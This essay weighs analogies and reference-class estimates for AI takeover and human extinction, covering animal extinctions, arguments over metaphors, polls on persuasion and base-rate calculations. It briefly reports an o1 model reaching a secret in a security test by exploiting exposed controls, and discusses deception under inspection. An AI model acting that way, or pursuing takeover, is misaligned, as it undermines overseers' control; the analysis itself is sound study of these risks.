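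Soares agrees that an AI might give people a decent future if it devoted even a trillionth of its resources to caring about them in exactly the right way, but he doubts that training will produce that kind of care. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an AI that wanted to preserve humanity to a conservationist who would remove malaria mosquitoes and flesh-eating parasites from nature if possible. The AI might likewise want to make some improvements first. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or hold people forever to the moral values of the 2020s. It might also count all animals equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

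Christiano replies that when ordinary people want to help someone, they ask what that person would like and stop if the person objects. He adds that an AI that could not work out how to help could leave people alone. Soares thinks human wishes are inconsistent enough that people could approve each step of a change and still end up with a result they would have hated. But his view shifted slightly during the exchange, and he came to think there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a misaligned AI would keep people alive but warp them.

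Soares's examples support the case against handing the future to an AI better than they support the claim that AI would cause extinction, because people survive in several of them. Humans stuck with the values of the 2020s would be like horses or chickens, kept well or perhaps badly. Anyone who thinks an AI's slight care for humans would not prevent extinction has to show that its edits to them would leave nothing human, or that it would care about something else entirely.

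Conservation shows another way that caring about other species can fail to protect them. Humanity spends over a billion times Christiano's $100 on nature, yet species continue to disappear. Sparing them is expensive because people want the same land, and those who pay for nature reserves are usually not those who clear forests. An AI with the whole solar system to itself would give up much less by sparing people, but that might not be true of an AI still confined to Earth and racing against others.

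*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. Keeping Earth habitable would set the AI back more than moving people into shelters would, so an AI that cared very slightly about people might boil the oceans but save the people. Slight care could also fail if the AI was impatient, or if several AIs were racing and could not agree to slow down. An AI might never get round to saving people, as people rarely get round to their least important plans. Slight care would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself, when killing people might help the AI win.

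One commenter objects that caring slightly about something is different from giving it a small share of one's resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents would spend the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 percent of it on apples. A billionth of all the galaxies an AI could reach might still be a whole galaxy, and the AI might prefer having that galaxy to keeping humans alive.

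The mathematics depends on how quickly the AI's other desires run out. Suppose it gives human welfare a small weight *w* and everything else a weight of 1 − *w*. If the value of each extra unit of resources never falls, the AI spends everything on its favourite project. If value instead grows with the logarithm of resources, the AI chooses the human share *h* that maximises

*w* ln(*h*) + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *h*)

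The answer is *h* = *w*, so an AI that gave people a weight of one billionth would spend one billionth of its resources on them. Nobody knows which description would fit a superintelligence better. The reply to the commenter is that even people who try to do the most good overall would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. That is true of people, but it applies to an AI only if the AI would resemble them in this way.

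*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives an 85 percent chance that AIs would have some small motivation to keep humans alive, and a 20 percent chance that this would not be enough. After allowing for AIs that care much more, it puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15 percent. Killing during the takeover and AIs that actively want people dead add several percentage points each, bringing the total to about 25 percent. Its average estimate is that about half of all people would die. These figures are guesses that assume misaligned AIs take over. Some of the small motivation is especially speculative because it would come from alien civilisations that might reward an AI for sparing humans.

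### Living alongside each other

A broader argument for optimism is that creatures with conflicting aims mostly settle into mutualism, in which both benefit, or else avoid or ignore each other. Ethiopian wolves, for example, walk among young gelada monkeys without attacking them, apparently because the monkeys make rodents easier to catch. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, and most people ignore plankton.

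According to this argument, greater power need not make disaster more likely. Power makes it easier to wipe out another group, but also easier to cooperate with that group or stay out of its way. On this view, without evidence about which will become easier faster, we should expect AIs and humans to settle into coexistence, as other creatures have.

But people leave jellyfish alone partly because they have no choice. Swarms of jellyfish have shut down nuclear power stations by blocking the intakes for cooling water. The operators clear the screens and restart the reactors because they cannot clear the sea. If they could easily remove every jellyfish for miles around, some of them probably would. The fact that people leave jellyfish alone now is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if removing them were easy.

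Stronger human groups often leave weaker ones alone because the weaker side can hit back. A large criminal gang, for example, may avoid fighting a small one because even a small gang can kill several of its members. People could deter an AI in this way while they controlled its power supply or could damage its factories. An AI that had secured both would have less reason to leave people alone, and if they could still build a rival AI, it would have a reason to interfere with them.

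Indifference is the most common relationship between species, and according to the argument, a very advanced AI might be indifferent to people too. Even on this argument, that would be fatal if the AI wanted, for example, to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere. An AI devoted to art or to mastering the game of Go might hardly affect anyone. Go is a poor example, however, because a full-sized board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so an AI that wanted to master the game exhaustively could always use more data centres.

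An AI might seek only limited resources. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI escaped into the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would consider it a failure and build another, because companies want AIs that persist with hard problems. His example is an early version of OpenAI's o1 model, which had to break into a computer in a security test. The target computer failed to start, so the model searched the network, found that the testers had accidentally left the controls for the test machines exposed, and started a new copy of the target with a command that revealed the secret it needed. This is good evidence of persistence but weaker evidence that an AI would seek unlimited resources, because the model did not go on to acquire more computers after finding the secret.

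Even an AI that wanted limited resources could be dangerous if it took them from the places where people live. Human indifference has done little harm to creatures in the deepest parts of the ocean compared with those in the Aral Sea, in Central Asia. In the 1960s, Soviet planners, who had no hostility toward the fish, began diverting much more water from the sea's two main rivers to grow cotton. Over the next few decades the sea lost about nine-tenths of its water, and what was left became too salty for most of the native species. The northern part recovered some of its fish because people who wanted them back had the money to build a dam to hold water there. After Kazakhstan finished the dam in 2005, the water rose and became less salty, and freshwater fish returned from the river.

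## Whether the comparisons are evidence or only persuasion

The story of the Aral Sea can support either side of the argument about AI, because a speaker can end it with the fish dying or go on to the dam that brought some fish back. Both versions are accurate, and a listener who hears only one can't tell what the speaker left out.

Speakers also have many comparisons to choose from. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, from the legal research institute LawAI, lists 55 ways of describing AI, including as a brain, an alien, an animal, a pollutant and the next stage of evolution. If people pick the one that suits a conclusion they already hold, their choice is not evidence for that conclusion.

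### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, objected at length in 2024 to the use of analogies as arguments about AI. He accepted analogies that explain an idea or describe how a speaker pictures AI, but said that speakers often offer them as arguments, and that audiences take them that way even when speakers don't intend it. In his view, a vivid comparison leaves people with a detailed picture of how future AIs will behave, although nobody has a credible model to support it.

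Barnett's main example came from a podcast on which Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when it is small, but it could tear someone's face off as an adult, however well its owners treat it. Barnett asked why Cotra chose a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, which he considered just as valid a comparison. He accepted that the chimpanzee shows that a good upbringing can fail, but saw no reason to think it a better guide than the retriever to how likely failure is. He suspected that Cotra didn't mention the retriever because it would have undermined her point.

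People have domesticated dogs but not chimpanzees, so whether an AI is more like one or the other depends on how well its developers can select for good behaviour. Hendrycks disagrees with Boudry and Friederich about this. The comparison is a good way to introduce the question, but facts about dogs and chimpanzees can't settle it.

His second example was the comparison with human evolution, which Soares uses to argue that an AI could end up with goals that its training did not aim at. Barnett asked why nobody compares AI training to what one person learns in a lifetime instead. He quoted the AI researcher Quintin Pope, who points out that prehistoric and modern people are different individuals who each learned from their own surroundings. They are like two systems trained on different data, not like one system that behaved well in training and badly after release. Pope's objection is sound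 against anyone who uses evolution to predict how a finished AI will behave in a new setting. It is weaker against the simpler claim that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another.

Barnett also thought that people who worry about AI examine reassuring analogies much more strictly than alarming ones, and quickly see what is wrong with comparing AI to a toaster or Google Maps. As Cotra said on the podcast, engineers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to do it, but nobody writes an AI's behaviour that way. Barnett agreed with this criticism and wanted the chimpanzee analogy held to the same standard. He recalled, though he admitted his recollection was unreliable, that comparing AIs to domesticated animals drew far more objections in online forums than comparing them to aliens, even though domesticated animals exist and nobody has met an alien.

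He accepted that a comparison could count as evidence if it was one case in a reference class, but only after a search for every relevant case, including counterexamples. For Cotra's example, that would mean counting all the kinds of animal that people have raised at home and finding how many turned on their owners.

### Reassuring metaphors

The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a broader complaint in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (Windows on Theory, 2023). He distrusts articles that say AI is nothing new because it resembles something familiar, and articles that say it will certainly have a particular effect because something similar did.

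One of the metaphors Barak criticizes is the "stochastic parrot", a phrase that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined for language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text. Barak accepts that the phrase describes the training correctly. But by Barak's estimate, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 was only slightly better at prediction than a version with a thirteenth as many parameters, giving the right next piece of text a probability of about 18 percent, compared with 14 percent. Yet its accuracy at subtracting three-digit numbers was 94 percent, compared with 9 percent for the smaller version, a much larger improvement than anyone relying on the metaphor would have expected.

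Barak discusses the idea of AI as a new species at greater length. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees', so some people expect an AI with a "brain" three times larger than ours to stand above us as we stand above chimpanzees. Barak is sure that engineers will eventually build at least one AI that resembles a creature with its own goals, but he doubts that most powerful AIs will be like that. He also argues that intelligence is not a single number. Nobody can rank even pure mathematicians from best to worst, because each of the top ones can prove theorems that others can't. He therefore expected a long period in which AIs would be better than people at some things and worse at others.

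He estimated how long this might last. If the hardest human skill takes *X* more factors of ten in computing power than the easiest, and computing power grows at the traditional pace of Moore's law, doubling about every two years, the period lasts roughly 7*X* years. A thousandfold gap would take 21 years to close. But developers have been buying many more chips as well as better ones, and by one estimate the computing power that goes into the largest models has grown about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes

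ln(1000) ÷ ln(4.2) ≈ 4.8 years

Barak is probably right that there is such a stage, but on these figures it would be much shorter than he suggested. An AI could also endanger people without being better than them at everything. The brown tree snake wiped out Guam's forest birds, even though crows can do many things that snakes can't.

Windows on Theory concludes that the best anyone can say is "This aspect of AI is like X". This fits Hesse's requirement well, because a speaker who has to name the aspect is much closer to naming a cause.

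### What would replace them

Barnett wanted people to drop most analogies and argue directly about how AI systems work. Several readers replied that this is impossible for a superintelligence, since nobody has one to study.

Commenters also questioned Barnett's alternative. He had described the future he thought likely so that readers could compare it with their own expectations. AIs would learn from human writing and fill largely human roles, and people would inspect them and choose the ones they trusted. Progress would be gradual and regulation would tighten. Barnett called this a "straightforward extrapolation" of the trends of 2024. One commenter objected that calling it "straightforward" left an assumption unstated, since a trend can continue in a straight line, speed up or break. The commenter described choosing among these as "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", because the choice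 relies on a sense of how such things usually go.

This is fair, but the extra steps are worth having. An extrapolation compares a technology with the same technology a few years earlier, so there are fewer differences to worry about than between AIs and apes. The forecast can also be proved wrong soon enough for people to learn from it. If regulation does not tighten, for example, Barnett was wrong about regulation. No event before a superintelligence exists could disprove the comparison of people to ants in the same way.

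Another commenter thought Barnett was criticising the wrong thing. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and somebody in the same debate had compared language models to mattresses. On this view, critics should ask what point a speaker is making and whether the comparison supports it, since the two things will always differ in other ways. Hinton once said that AI takeover is like nuclear war because everybody loses. That is a reasonable way to explain why rival countries might cooperate to prevent a takeover, even though a bomb has no goals and does nothing until someone uses it.

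Barnett broadly agreed, but replied that comparisons carry associations the speaker may not intend. To him, "alien" suggests a being that shares no history or concepts with people, and perhaps a film monster bent on extermination. An AI trained on human writing would share many human concepts, so listeners might accept something false without noticing. A third commenter thought familiar comparisons were more dangerous, because people know they can't predict aliens but easily assume that future AIs will behave like today's language models. Both worries are plausible, and which one applies probably depends on how much the listener's idea of aliens comes from films.

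The same commenter defended stricter scrutiny of reassuring analogies because wrongly expecting safety could kill everyone, whereas wrongly expecting a catastrophe would delay some benefits and might add a little to other risks. That may be a good reason to build AI more slowly, but it isn't evidence that an AI resembles a chimpanzee.

The most practical suggestion was to offer analogies in pairs. Most people need something concrete to think about, so a speaker could give two plausible comparisons and explain where AI falls between them. A pair is useful only if the other side would have chosen the second comparison. Cotra's podcast host had raised the idea of AI as a tool straight after the chimpanzee comparison, but Barnett thought this was a weak opposing analogy because few well-informed optimists believe that AI is like Google Maps.

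A dispute over AI image generators shows how useful comparisons can be. Artists who sued the companies called the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that hold compressed copies of their pictures. According to LawAI, others have replied that such a system is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The first comparison suggests that the companies broke copyright law, and the second that they may not have. Together they direct attention to how much of the original pictures a trained model stores, which engineers can investigate.

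Defenders of analogies also conceded that analogies are weak evidence. One suggested, as a rule of thumb, that if two people can keep answering each other's reference classes with new ones, they are only exchanging analogies with numbers attached. Insurers can use past house fires to price a policy because hardly anyone disputes that the house being insured belongs in the same class as the earlier ones. Nobody has found a set of cases that both sides accept as a reference class for superintelligence.

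### Miller's list of disasters

In January 2026, the economist James Miller catalogued precedents for thirteen kinds of failure to answer sceptics who dismiss the danger from AI as fantasy because no superintelligence has ever existed. He replies that the separate parts of the danger have existed many times, which is probably the strongest recent defence of arguing from precedent.

Miller gives two examples of deception under inspection. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and made the car run cleanly until the test was over. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and because the hosts throw out eggs that look wrong, the cuckoos' eggs have come to match the hosts' own. Only the engineers planned their deception, but in both cases an inspector removed whatever failed, which favoured anything that could pass without being what the inspector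 wanted. A pattern that occurs in both engine software and birds' nests probably does not depend on the details of either, so we have some reason to look for it in AI training as well. This is better than a single analogy because Miller supplies a cause that could also operate in AI training.

Miller's section on hired soldiers describes ten cases in which someone gave power to an outsider and regretted it, from Carthage's unpaid mercenaries to IBM, which let Microsoft keep control of the operating system for its personal computers. These cases do not show how often such arrangements fail. If they were the only failures among 20 arrangements, the failure rate would be 50%, but among 2,000 it would be 0.5%.

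The missing cases are easy to find. In 1792, hundreds of Louis XVI's Swiss Guards died after defending his palace against a revolutionary crowd, and Gurkha soldiers from Nepal have served Britain for more than two centuries. Miller wrote the catalogue with extensive help from an AI, which suggests that anyone can now produce a long list of precedents for almost any claim in an afternoon. An optimist could use the same system to list thirteen ways powerful newcomers have made life better.

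Readers may even disagree about whether a case went badly, depending on whose side they take. Napoleon sent Polish soldiers to put down a revolt by formerly enslaved people in what is now Haiti, and some of the Poles changed sides. Miller correctly lists this as an example of hired soldiers turning against their employer, but most people today would say that the deserters were right. An AI that refused an order to commit an atrocity would likewise be out of its owner's control.

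The catalogue shows that worries about superintelligence follow patterns seen before, but Miller sometimes goes much further. He writes that advanced AIs will "inevitably" discover the advantages of seizing power, and that people are taking on roles "that history has already shown to be fatally exposed". To support such claims, he would need cases chosen without regard to how they ended, such as every foreign regiment that guarded a European king between 1500 and 1800. The economist Zachary Freitas-Groff has attempted something similar for animal extinctions.

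A list that included soldiers who stayed loyal would also be more useful to people who want to prevent a disaster. Carthage delayed its soldiers' wages before they rebelled, and rulers in post-Roman Britain fell behind on payments before their Saxon mercenaries rebelled. But employers of loyal soldiers may have paid late just as often, so these two cases alone don't show that late pay caused the revolts. Finding out what kept soldiers loyal would require comparing those who rebelled with those who didn't.

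### How often people argue this way

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the reasons people give for their views on AI risk. It uses the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from 2018 to March 2026, except for two that were unavailable. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the summaries into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises. A third model compared their work and made the final decision. Two doctoral students then checked 200 of the chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

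This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 were about existential risk. The researchers classed 106 of these as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral. They then grouped the chains of reasoning by the cause each relied on. These are some of the groups:

| Argument | Side | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | Pessimistic | 14 | 12 |
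| AI makes humans obsolete and succeeds them as a species | Pessimistic | 7 | 6 |
| A gap in intelligence makes AI uncontrollable | Pessimistic | 6 | 4 |
| Competitive selection makes AI dominant | Pessimistic | 2 | 1 |
| No credible path leads to superintelligence soon | Optimistic | 10 | 10 |
| AI lacks the drives that evolution gave humans | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| AI's indifference or curiosity protects humanity | Optimistic | 3 | 3 |

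The idea of a successor species is therefore fairly common among the pessimists but not their main argument. In the researchers' summary it ends with humans "marginalized or obsolete", which is closer to the fate of Butler's horses than to the western black rhino's. More surprisingly, the last row shows that three guests thought AIs' indifference or curiosity might protect people, perhaps because the AIs would lose interest in humans and turn to other AIs. These guests share the premise of Hawking's story about the ants, that AIs may be indifferent to people, but reach the opposite conclusion, presumably because they do not expect the AIs to want anything that people need.

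The table counts kinds of reasoning rather than images, so a guest who mentioned gorillas could appear in several of the pessimistic rows. It also covers only one podcast, whose guests often work in science or technology.

One pair of speakers in the study relied on competing analogies. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and an optimist, compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by improving it over decades. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The study used language models to judge whether each disagreement would disappear if the speakers settled a deeper one. According to the models, the disagreement over these analogies would disappear if LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed on whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. This is a single case, judged by language models, but it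 supports Barnett's view that analogies often express a forecast that the speaker already holds.

Koçak and colleagues found that, among the deepest disagreements over existential risk, about 40 percent concerned causes, 26 percent concerned forecasts and only 19 percent concerned facts. Telling a sceptic that gorillas are endangered is therefore unlikely to change their mind, because they already know this and disagree about whether an AI would act as humans did, for the same reasons.

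### How well it persuades

Researchers at AI Impacts have tested whether members of the public find such arguments persuasive. Their *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a version of Ngo's second species argument, which goes in four steps from human dominance over other animals to AI's dominance over humans.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four small polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, rated how compelling it was and gave a new estimate. Some people read a control argument, which was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music.

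In the main poll of 500 people, 65 percent kept their earlier estimate, 20 percent (about 100 people) raised it and 15 percent (about 75) lowered it. If each of those 175 people had chosen a direction by coin toss, a gap at least that large would still have appeared about 7 percent of the time. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percent.

The second species argument ranked in the middle. Arguments about human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing AI to make dangerous tools, raised estimates more, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst. But the poll divided 500 people among eleven texts, so only about 45 read each one, and perhaps nine of those raised their estimate. The order could easily change if someone repeated the poll.

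The results for the control argument are another reason for caution. It ranked third from the bottom for raising people's estimates but third from the top for being compelling. Some readers may have meant that it made a compelling point about music. Others gave answers that are hard to explain, including one who rated an argument four out of five and then lowered their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

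Counterarguments had a larger effect. The first poll printed some under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. One counterargument to the second species argument was Carlsmith's point about chimpanzees and mice, but with elephants and beetles. An older experiment, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, compared several essays about AI risk and found little evidence that any was more persuasive than the others.

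None of this shows how much an image adds, because AI Impacts tested a list of premises, not a story about a gorilla. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same premises and adding the gorilla for only one of them. LawAI describes a similar study from 2011, in which people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher policing than those who read about it as a "virus", although policing was the more popular answer in both groups. Gerard Steen and colleagues found no such effect in a 2014 follow-up. Critics may be right that analogies mislead people, but the evidence that a single comparison changes many minds is weak.

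### What each comparison can do

Hawking's anthill analogy makes it easy to understand how a person can kill without malice. It isn't needed to prove that this can happen, since real building projects have wiped out insects, and it can't supply a base rate because Hawking made it up. It is more informative when compared with the treatment of great crested newts. In England, a builder who finds them on a site usually needs a licence to disturb them and may have to pay for new ponds. Builders have as much power over newts as over ants, but the newts are safer because other people care about them and can make builders obey the rules. Anyone who thinks the ants better represent our future has to explain why nobody would be able to protect us in the same way.

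The case of gorillas proves that a species can lose control of its future to a more capable one that is not trying to harm it. The comparison is riskier as an explanation, because listeners are likely to imagine one clever ape outwitting another, when a whole society with guns and farms endangered gorillas. Estimating how often this happens would also require counting cases where a less capable species lives unharmed alongside a more capable one, as beetles do with elephants.

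AI Impacts suggests relations between countries as an alternative comparison, since powerful countries have not wiped out weaker ones and most colonies eventually became independent. This is mildly reassuring, but Australia and the United States are less reassuring examples, because settlers and their descendants came to outnumber the original inhabitants and still govern.

The rise of oxygen is the best of these comparisons for explaining how countless small actors can change a whole planet without a plan, and the geological evidence shows that this is possible. Miller calls it a "concrete, extinction-level precedent", which is more than geologists can support without a record of the species that died. The rise of oxygen is also a single event, and the cyanobacteria that caused it may have been unusual even among photosynthetic microbes. Older forms of photosynthesis gave off no oxygen and,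 as far as anyone knows, never transformed the atmosphere in this way.

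## Turning animal extinctions into a probability

These arguments seldom mention harmless cases, such as photosynthetic microbes that never changed the atmosphere. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff tried to count both harmless and harmful cases among intelligent animals. He wanted starting estimates of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources it would end up controlling. The work won a prize in a contest on AI risk, though he described it as rough and non-academic.

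### From half the megafauna to 0.11 percent

He gives the most weight to a reference class of "relatively superintelligent" species, meaning those much more intelligent than the species already around them. It isn't obvious which animals qualify, so he tried humans alone, then all great apes, then all primates. He also included mammals that people had introduced to new places. These were not always more intelligent than the native animals, but they suddenly brought abilities the natives had never faced.

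About 50 percent of megafauna species died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only member of the class, the base rate is 50 percent. But there are eight living species of great ape, counting humans, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows the other seven have driven nothing extinct. The average for a great ape is therefore

50% ÷ 8 = 6.25%

and the average for one of about 450 primate species is

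50% ÷ 450 ≈ 0.11%

He repeated this with other measures of loss, including the 67 percent of megafauna genera that died out and the 16 percent of living mammal species that might die out within a century. The figures for introduced mammals were much lower. Each introduced predator species raised a native bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and introduced plant-eaters did not raise it.

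People took tens of thousands of years to do most of this damage, but an AI might work faster, so Freitas-Groff used two timescales. The first assumes that AI changes the world at the pace of an animal species, so in its first fifty years it would cause almost none of the damage that humans did. The second measures time in computation. He estimated how much computation all human brains had done by the end of the megafauna extinctions, and put the chance that AI would do as much within ten years of its arrival at 24.7 percent. Multiplying the 67 percent loss of genera by that chance gives a ten-year figure of 16.5 percent. He treated AI as certain to do that much computation within fifty years, so the fifty-year figure stays at 67 percent.

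Using the fast clock means assuming that the rate of damage rises in proportion to the speed of thinking. But acting also takes time. Hunters had to reach Australia, and an AI would have to build things or persuade people to act for it, so Freitas-Groff kept the slow clock as well.

For the first fifty years after a superhuman AI appears, the species class gives chances of extinction from 0 to 67 percent, with an arithmetic mean of 6.69 percent and a geometric mean of 0.524 percent. After combining this class with others, Freitas-Groff put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The date is misleading for the species figures, because they would apply to 2070 only if a superhuman AI had appeared in about 2020.

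### Why the two averages disagree

The three megafauna figures above, 50, 6.25 and 0.11 percent, have an arithmetic mean of 18.8 percent. To get a geometric mean, Freitas-Groff first converts each probability to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For three figures, he would then multiply the odds, take the cube root and convert the result back to a probability, which here is about 4 percent.

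Tiny figures pull down a geometric mean much more than an arithmetic mean, which large figures dominate. The full fifty-year list has many tiny figures because the human-based ones become zeros under the slow clock. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the smallest figure above zero, but the mean is still very low.

Some forecasters recommend the geometric mean for pooling several people's answers to one question, but Freitas-Groff's figures are more like rival theories about which animals an AI would resemble. If someone gives a one-in-three chance to the theory that humans are the right comparison, and accepts that it implies a 50 percent chance of extinction, their overall chance must be at least one in six, however small the other figures are. The geometric mean can fall below that minimum and the arithmetic mean can't, so the arithmetic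 mean is the better choice here.

It also makes the result depend heavily on a few entries. Freitas-Groff lists 17 figures for the damage a species does over its lifetime, and their simple average is about 12 percent. The four figures for humans make up more than four-fifths of the sum. Without them, the average is less than 3 percent.

His published lifetime averages are inconsistent. The summary table gives an arithmetic mean of 8.91 percent and a geometric mean of 1.19 percent, but the section on species gives 11.0 and 1.94 percent. The fifty-year averages also differ from the summary, with the species section giving 8.24 and 0.907 percent. Both arithmetic means are about 23 percent higher in the species section, so he probably changed the weights and updated only one table. This discrepancy matters much less than the choice between arithmetic and geometric means.

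### Resources and survival

What most surprised Freitas-Groff was how far AI control of resources exceeded the chance of extinction. Control ranged from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of about 16 and 26 percent, whereas the averages for extinction were about 4 and 0.03 percent. These are the fifty-year arithmetic means for each class:

| Reference class | Chance of human extinction | Share of resources controlled |
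|---|---|---|
| Relatively superintelligent species | 6.69% | 5.99% |
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | Not estimated |
| Earlier inventions | 3.94% | 13.7% (chance of transforming the world) |
| Governments and companies | Not estimated | 20% |
| AI systems up to 2023 | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Defective products | 2.29% | Not estimated |

Resource control comes out higher overall because of governments, companies, inventions and automation. In the species class, the two figures are nearly equal. But Freitas-Groff measured animals' losses partly by the land people use and the weight of their livestock, which misses much of the control that Bostrom and Russell had in mind. For example, people can decide whether a gorilla reserve continues to exist even if they farm none of it.

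The 30.5 percent average for AI systems is probably a mistake, since Freitas-Groff gives the range for that class as 34.3 to 69.3 percent, and an average can't be below the lowest number in its range. Correcting it would widen the gap.

The columns also measure different things. A 20 percent share could mean that AI will certainly run a fifth of the economy, or that it has a one-in-five chance of running everything. In the comments on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff explained that people would keep their autonomy even with AIs controlling resources, if people decided what the AIs did with them. His own rough guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over 10 percent of the future.

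Even a speaker who proved that AI would take control would still need to explain why nobody would survive. The numbers illustrate this despite their problems. Suppose the 16 percent is the chance of a takeover and AI could cause extinction only after one. If the chance of extinction is 4 percent, people would survive about three in four takeovers.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the outcomes further into extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence. They argue that evidence for one step towards such an outcome does not automatically support the next, and they decline to put a probability on extinction.

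### Whether to divide by eight

Freitas-Groff was right to look for intelligent species that did no harm, because leaving them out is the mistake Barnett criticized. But dividing by eight makes sense only if a superhuman AI is as likely to resemble an orangutan as a human. If people endangered other animals because they could build on one another's discoveries indefinitely, an AI that could do the same should be compared with people alone, and the division is unjustified. Freitas-Groff partly concedes this. He thinks humans may be a special case, but notes that they are also the most intelligent species, so the danger from AI could be greater than his averages imply.

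The divisor also depends on decisions that have nothing to do with intelligence. Zoologists recognised seven living species of great ape until 2017, when they classified a small population of orangutans in Sumatra as an eighth. With seven species, the 6.25 percent would have been 7.1 percent.

Another problem is that there may be many AIs. Suppose each AI has a one-in-eight chance of being the kind that does what humans did. If eight AIs appear and their characters are independent, the chance that at least one is of that kind is

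1 − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 66%

Freitas-Groff noticed the same effect when he looked at accidents with existing AI. Counting each company, patent or publication as a separate source of risk raised his estimate of the probability of extinction by a factor of 10 to 100. He called treating these sources as independent an unrealistic simplification, and he was right, because AIs trained in similar ways would probably share faults. But in a multipolar AI economy, dividing by eight could still greatly understate the danger.

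The 50 percent is the chance that a randomly chosen megafauna species died out, and humans are not a random species. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, to cause human extinction. On the other hand, people use land, energy and metals that an AI economy would also use, so they might compete with it more directly than sloths competed with hunters.

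The sample is also effectively smaller than the hundreds of species that died out, because only one species, humans, caused the extinctions, on a handful of continents. If the cause was something peculiar to humans, each additional extinct sloth or kangaroo species adds little evidence about what a different kind of intelligence would do.

Freitas-Groff left out plants and microbes, partly because research on animals was easier to find and understand. He mentions that cyanobacteria may have frozen the Earth and that burrowing worms may have ended the Ediacaran fauna, some of the earliest large organisms, but he includes neither case in his averages. He also left out the brown tree snake and the rosy wolfsnail because he counted only introduced mammals. Adding only these four cases would instead bias the result upward. A fair count would also need every other introduced snake and snail, including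 those that did little harm, and an enormous number of microbes that never altered the climate.

### The other humans

A commenter on the forum suggested that people facing AI might be more like Neanderthals facing *Homo sapiens* than like mammoths. Neanderthals and our ancestors ate similar food and lived in similar places, and AIs may likewise compete with people more than people compete with elephants.

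Freitas-Groff had considered this. The human genus has had about 18 species, and he thought ours might have driven one of them, the Neanderthals, to extinction. He found the case much weaker for *Homo floresiensis*, a very small human from the Indonesian island of Flores. One in 18 is 5.6 percent, which is within the range of his averages for other animals. He thought the number was too uncertain to include, but its similarity to those averages led him to give the species class more weight.

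Most of those 18 species disappeared before our own had spread far, so they are poor evidence of how it treated its relatives. At least three relatives were still alive within the past 100,000 years: Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*. The rate of human-caused extinction among these three is 33 percent if we blame people only for the Neanderthals, and 100 percent if we blame them for all three.

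Freitas-Groff cites research that attributes most extinctions in the genus Homo to climate change. He also excludes species that disappeared by interbreeding with ours, which complicates even the Neanderthal case, since most people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA. Humans and AIs can't interbreed, so this kind of partial survival has no obvious equivalent with AI. Other Homo species are probably the best match for a contest between two capable species, but there are too few of them, and too little agreement about why they died out, to estimate a probability.

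### Reference class tennis

The answer changes even more when we choose other groups of animals. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compiled figures for mammals that died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. All but the first row below come from that period.

| Group to which humans supposedly belong | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| An average species in the fossil record, over 50 years | 0.005% |
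| Larger mammals in sub-Saharan Africa | 5% |
| Mammals weighing 50 to 150 kg, worldwide | 36% |
| Larger mammals in Australasia | 67% |
| Mammals weighing more than 1,000 kg, worldwide | 79% |

The first row follows from Steinhardt's estimate that a species has about one chance in a million of dying out each year. Most adult humans belong in the 50 to 150 kg row. Someone who expects AI to arrive suddenly could choose Australasia, where the animals had never met people, and someone who expects a slow arrival could choose Africa. The percentage then mostly reflects what they already believed about the speed of AI progress.

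Yudkowsky calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. One opponent had classed belief in an intelligence explosion with prophecies of a new world, which had a success rate of zero. Robin Hanson grouped the next big change with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and forecast an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggest that anyone expecting business as usual will look foolish.

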